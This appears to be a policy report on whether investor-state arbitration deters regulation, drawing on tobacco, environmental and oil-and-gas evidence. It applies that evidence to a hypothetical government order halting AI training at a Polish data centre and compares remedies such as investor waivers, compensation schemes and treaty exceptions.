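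Carolina Moehlecke tested this more systematically in her dissertation, *Information and risk*, using monthly data on anti-smoking policies in 95 countries from 1973 to 2016. While companies were challenging a policy in international cases, it spread more slowly than similar unchallenged policies. Her interviews suggest that governments with little experience of arbitration were waiting to learn how risky the policies were. Once they knew more, rich countries promptly adopted the policies, but developing countries did not. *Investor-state dispute settlement mechanisms*, a 2026 Banque de France review by Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard, reports that a 2023 study by Delpeuch also found a chilling effect on tobacco regulation.

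New Zealand waited three years because it didn't know whether Australia would win against Philip Morris. Australia and Uruguay both won and kept their laws, which Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (2016) cites as evidence against regulatory chill, but Australia's victory could not undo New Zealand's delay. A similar delay would do more damage in AI, where the model a government wanted to stop would probably be obsolete by the time an award clarified the law.

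### Environmental rules

Berge and Berger tested whether investor claims discourage states from regulating to protect the environment. They counted the environmental laws and regulations that 112 countries issued between 1990 and 2017, and compared these counts with data on 855 investor claims, 133 of which challenged environmental measures. They compared each country with itself over time to allow for differences between countries.

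An earlier version of *Do investor-state dispute settlement cases influence domestic environmental regulation?* (Berge and Berger, 2021) found no overall effect from either pending or lost claims. But countries with very capable administrations issued fewer environmental rules when they had more claims pending. Only seven countries, including Germany, Austria, Belgium and the United Kingdom, had average capacity scores high enough to show this effect. Countries with weak administrations issued more rules as claims increased. The published version also finds a stronger negative relationship between claims and regulation in countries with very capable administrations.

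They attribute this to capable ministries telling each other about claims and checking new laws against them. They suggest that some of this caution may be sensible risk management. In Poland, environmental rule-making seemed to fall as pending claims rose, but that simple comparison does not account for anything else that changed in the country.

The study cannot rule out regulatory chill in the other countries. It counts weak and strict laws equally, so it would miss a government that weakened its plan before passing it. It also cannot detect a country that held back because someone had sued its neighbour, as happened with tobacco.

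*Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* (Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen, 2021) examines what happened to the disputed rules in 370 claims against a specific regulation. In 87 of these, or 24%, the state later dropped the rule or changed it in the investor's favour, and in 20 cases it did so despite winning the arbitration. The percentage is approximate, because the draft's figures for changed, unchanged and unclear cases add up to 401. The 87 cases also include rules that expired or that a domestic court struck down. Slovakia's ban on health insurance profits would count, for example, although it ended because of a ruling by the country's constitutional court, not fear of Achmea's claim.

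### Oil and gas

The best-known figure in this debate is US$340 billion, the upper estimate of what governments might owe investors if they cancelled the oil and gas projects that are incompatible with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. *Ending the Era of Investor-State Dispute Settlement* (Tienhaara, Thrasher and Gallagher, 2025) cites it from a study that Tienhaara and others published in *Science* in 2022. The figure assumes an oil price of US$100 a barrel, according to Iberrakene and colleagues. It is about three times the total of all the awards they counted up to 2023, roughly US$113 billion. The estimate does not show whether the prospect of owing such sums changed any government's decision.

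Statements by governments are more direct evidence. *Unlocking the Investment Arbitration System to Phase Out Fossil Fuels* (Dupré and Kpenou, 2026) reports that Denmark, Germany and New Zealand have acknowledged designing some phase-out decisions partly to reduce the risk of disputes. Denmark plans to end its North Sea oil and gas production only in 2050. Tienhaara and colleagues report that New Zealand's former climate minister said concern about investor claims was one reason the country had not acted more aggressively. In an OECD survey that Dupré and Kpenou cite, 22% of respondents reported more than one threat of a claim over climate policy and said they had repeatedly considered the risk when designing measures.

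Dupré and Kpenou work for a think tank that campaigns against investment arbitration, and Tienhaara and colleagues want governments to abolish it. The admissions are still some evidence, since ministers rarely like to say that a foreign company influenced them. But a minister who wants to keep oil jobs and tax revenue can also use a treaty as an excuse.

### Why abandoned measures are hard to observe

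If a minister drops a draft order after a lawyer's warning, the public may never learn of the order or the warning. The government doesn't want to look weak, and the company doesn't want its threat known. Researchers therefore hear of only some cases, probably the more extreme ones. They also tend to start with cases where a government is known to have backed down and look for the cause, which leaves out governments that ignored a threat. Canada, for example, kept its ban on lindane throughout Chemtura's claim.

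Even when a government is known to have backed down, it may have had several reasons. Canada considered plain cigarette packaging in the 1990s but gave it up. IISD reports that many people believe the threat of a NAFTA claim deterred the government, but a 1995 Supreme Court ruling against the country's tobacco law ended the debate. Ghana let foreign companies mine in protected forests after they threatened arbitration. Berge and Berger report that sources there told Tienhaara the government was more afraid of damage to its reputation than of losing the case.

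Interviews with officials have not settled whether the risk of claims delays public measures. Cote's *A Chilling Effect* found no consistent evidence among more than 100 officials, most of them in Canada, that this risk deterred regulation. Van Harten and Scott interviewed 51 policy insiders, mainly in Ontario, and concluded that concern about claims had changed some policies (IISD, *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*). Many of their interviewees worked in environment or trade ministries, where officials are more likely to notice a conflict with a treaty.

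### When a claim would change the decision

A government that weighs costs and benefits orders a halt if

H > L + A

where H is the expected harm that the halt avoids, L is the economic loss that the government counts, and A is the expected award. Without an investment treaty, it would order the halt whenever H was greater than L. The treaty therefore changes the decision only if H lies between L and L + A.

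Suppose a 12-month halt at the Polish data centre costs Poland €300 million in lost taxes, wages and services. Adding the expected award of €144 million from the earlier calculation brings the total to €444 million, so Poland should order the halt if it avoids more than that in expected harm. Without the risk of a claim, the threshold would be €300 million. If the feared disaster would cost Poland €100 billion, the risk of a claim means the halt has to reduce the chance of that disaster by 0.44 percentage points instead of 0.3.

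#### A visible catastrophe

If a runaway system is attacking hospitals and a halt would avoid €5 billion of expected harm, Poland should order the halt even if it is certain to lose the case and pay the full €600 million. It would also be less likely to lose, because evidence of that harm would also support its defences.

Germany's dealings with Vattenfall illustrate the difference. Berge and Berger report that after Vattenfall brought a claim over a coal plant in Hamburg in 2009, the city's government gave the plant a more favourable permit. Two years later, within days of the Fukushima disaster, Germany ordered operators to stop its oldest reactors, including one that Vattenfall partly owned. The company and the treaty were the same in both cases, but the public could see the nuclear accident on television, while the permit dispute was less visible.

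#### An early or precautionary halt

Before anything has gone wrong, nobody can measure H well. One adviser might think the halt reduces the risk of the €100 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points, and another might say one percentage point. The expected harm avoided is then €50 million or €1 billion, and the €444 million threshold lies between the two. The finance ministry's estimate of the award could decide the matter, partly because it looks more reliable than either forecast of the risk.

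Weak evidence also increases the expected award. If the owner's chance of winning on the merits rose from 40% to 80%, the expected award would double to €288 million and the threshold would rise to €588 million. The risk of a claim would therefore deter Poland most from acting early, when a halt may also do the most good.

#### A partial halt

A partial halt can have the same problem. If Poland stops one data centre and the developer moves the training run to another, Poland prevents little harm but may still owe the first owner compensation. Sparing the other sites could also support a discrimination claim. A government considering a narrow halt to save money should check whether narrowing it would reduce the benefit more than the compensation it owes.

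The inequality also leaves out political incentives. Arbitrators would probably issue the award years later, when other ministers were in office, so the government that ordered the halt might give the award less weight than it should. But a halt could protect people everywhere, while taxpayers in Poland, which has about 0.5% of the world's population, would pay the whole award. A government that counted only harm to its own people would undervalue the halt even without a treaty, and the prospect of an award would discourage it further from ordering one.

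### Whether compensation leads to better decisions

A government may ignore the losses of foreign owners, who cannot vote. If it does, it will order some halts that do more harm than good. Having to pay compensation makes it count those losses. But if the government already counts them, adding the award counts the same loss twice, and it will order halts too rarely.

Compensation can also make a halt easier to carry out. An owner who expects payment has less reason to fight the order in court, lobby against it or hide test results that might lead to a halt.

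The main economic argument against full compensation is that it encourages companies to build things that the state may have to ban. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro made this argument about land in 1984, and Emma Aisbett, Larry Karp and Carol McAusland later applied it to foreign investment. Suppose a data centre costs €1 billion to build, and its future income is worth €1.2 billion if it can operate and nothing if a government bans its work. If the chance of a ban is 30%, the expected income is €840 million, which is less than the building cost, so the data centre should not be built. If the state promises to replace all lost income, the owner gets €1.2 billion either way and will build. The state then faces a larger bill for a ban, which makes it less willing to order one.

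Repaying only the construction cost would not solve this problem. The owner would expect €840 million in income plus €300 million in compensation, more than the €1 billion it spends. Repaying half the cost would reduce the total to €990 million, just too little to justify building. A state could also refuse compensation for anything built after a clear public warning, while paying in full for older sites.

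Horn's *Investment Treaty Reform When Regulatory Chill Causes Global Warming* compares treaty reforms in an economic model. Lower compensation and wider exceptions can solve the problem of investments that regulation makes worthless, but one of the two governments might refuse them. Ending investors' right to sue is less effective at reducing regulatory chill but more acceptable to both governments. These results are theoretical, and no one has tested them on AI.

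### What states can do before a halt

The table compares the remedies. The times are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Who must agree | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver in a permit, subsidy or grid contract | The state and the company | Months for a new project | Does not bind owners who have not signed |
| Compensation scheme set in advance | Parliament, and perhaps the European Commission | One to three years | Owners can refuse the money and sue |
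| Joint interpretation | The governments that signed the treaty | Months | Cannot rewrite the treaty |
| New exception in a treaty | The governments that signed the treaty | Years | Leaves other treaties unchanged |
| Ending a treaty and its sunset clause | The governments that signed the treaty | Years | Also removes protection against abuse |
| Waiver in an international AI agreement | Every participating government | Probably many years | Does not bind countries that stay out |

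#### Waivers from the companies

Germany's coal phase-out is the best model for reducing the risk of claims. In February 2021 the government signed a contract to pay the lignite companies RWE and LEAG €4.35 billion for closing their mines and power plants. In return, the companies gave up their legal claims, including claims under the Energy Charter Treaty. That year, RWE sued the Netherlands, which had offered it nothing for its coal plant there. The comparison between the two countries is imperfect, because RWE is German and had no treaty claim against Germany, but LEAG's Czech owners might have tried to bring one.

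A waiver binds only those who agree to it. The Swiss energy company AET, which had not signed the lignite contract, sued Germany over the coal phase-out in 2023. Poland would therefore need signatures from the data centre's American parent, the Polish subsidiary and every holding company in between. It should also require any future buyer of the shares to sign. The company might still argue that it cannot give up in advance a right that two states created by treaty. Poland's best protection would be a specific waiver, limited to safety halts, that the company gave in exchange for some benefit.

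Poland would have the most bargaining power before it grants a permit, a tax reduction or a scarce grid connection. In exchange for the waiver, it could promise a quick hearing and a fixed payment for long halts. An owner has little reason to sign once it has everything it needs, but many AI companies will want more electricity or permission to expand.

#### A compensation scheme

Parliament could instead decide in advance what the state will pay during a halt. The scheme might cover loan payments and wages but not lost profits, and exclude any company whose negligence caused the emergency. This compensation would make a halt look fairer to arbitrators, and Poland could require owners to give up their treaty claims before receiving any money.

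The scheme could pay less than the owner's whole loss. In the 12-month example, many owners would accept €150 million now rather than pursue an uncertain claim worth €144 million on average. But Poland would probably also have to pay developers that have no treaty rights, including Polish ones. With ten similar data centres, the scheme would cost €1.5 billion, which could be more than the expected awards.

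State aid rules could also delay a compensation scheme. The European Commission approved RWE's €2.6 billion share of the German coal payments only in December 2023, almost three years after the contract was signed. A government should seek approval for its compensation formula before an emergency.

#### Changes to the treaties

Poland and the United States could issue a joint interpretation that the security exception covers a serious risk of losing control of an AI system. They clarified that exception once before, in 2004. Arbitrators would have to take the new interpretation into account, but might give it little weight if the governments issued it after a claim had begun. The American government might not agree to it, since it threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules in 2025.

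A new treaty exception would be clearer. The Pacific trade pact (CPTPP) lets its members block investor claims over tobacco control measures. A similar clause for AI would need to define a safety halt and specify who decides whether an order qualifies. Otherwise a government could use the clause to protect a domestic competitor.

An AI clause should bar claims against safety measures. In *Eco Oro v Colombia*, a Canadian mining company challenged measures to protect high-altitude wetlands. As Tienhaara and colleagues explain, the tribunal found that the measures fell within the treaty's environmental exception but held that Colombia still had to compensate the company. An AI clause that only allowed governments to protect safety could likewise leave them owing compensation.

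Ending a treaty goes further, but the governments must also end its sunset clause, as 23 EU members did among themselves in 2020. Colombia announced in March 2026 that it would leave the investment arbitration system, and in January 2026 the European Commission started legal action against 16 member states still in the Energy Charter Treaty, according to Dupré and Kpenou.

Ending treaties might reduce investment only slightly. Iberrakene and colleagues cite several studies that found treaties attracted investment, but note that market size and infrastructure can matter more to investors. Brazil has never accepted investor–state arbitration in its treaties, yet it attracts a typical amount of foreign investment for South America. But without treaties, an AI company would lose protection against a government that shut it down to help a rival or punish its owner. Tienhaara and colleagues report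 that clean energy investors have brought at least 123 claims, so the system does not protect only harmful industries.

#### A waiver in an agreement on AI

If several governments agreed to halt dangerous AI development together, the same agreement could bar investors from bringing claims over a halt that follows its rules. One such clause could change many investment treaties at once. Dupré and Kpenou cite a precedent in taxation, where a single multilateral agreement updated a large network of bilateral treaties.

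The waiver would work only if the investors' home states joined, because an agreement between European countries alone would not take away an American or Chinese company's rights. If the United States joined but Singapore did not, an American laboratory might still be able to claim against Britain through a Singaporean holding company. The agreement would therefore need to deny protection to companies controlled by nationals of a participating country.

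Negotiations could take years, which is too long for a government facing an emergency. An EU ban on paying awards, modelled on the rules for sanctioned investors, would not need consent from the United States or China, but courts outside the EU could ignore it. For the next few years, a European government that wants to be able to stop AI training cheaply should start with the data centres it has not yet approved.
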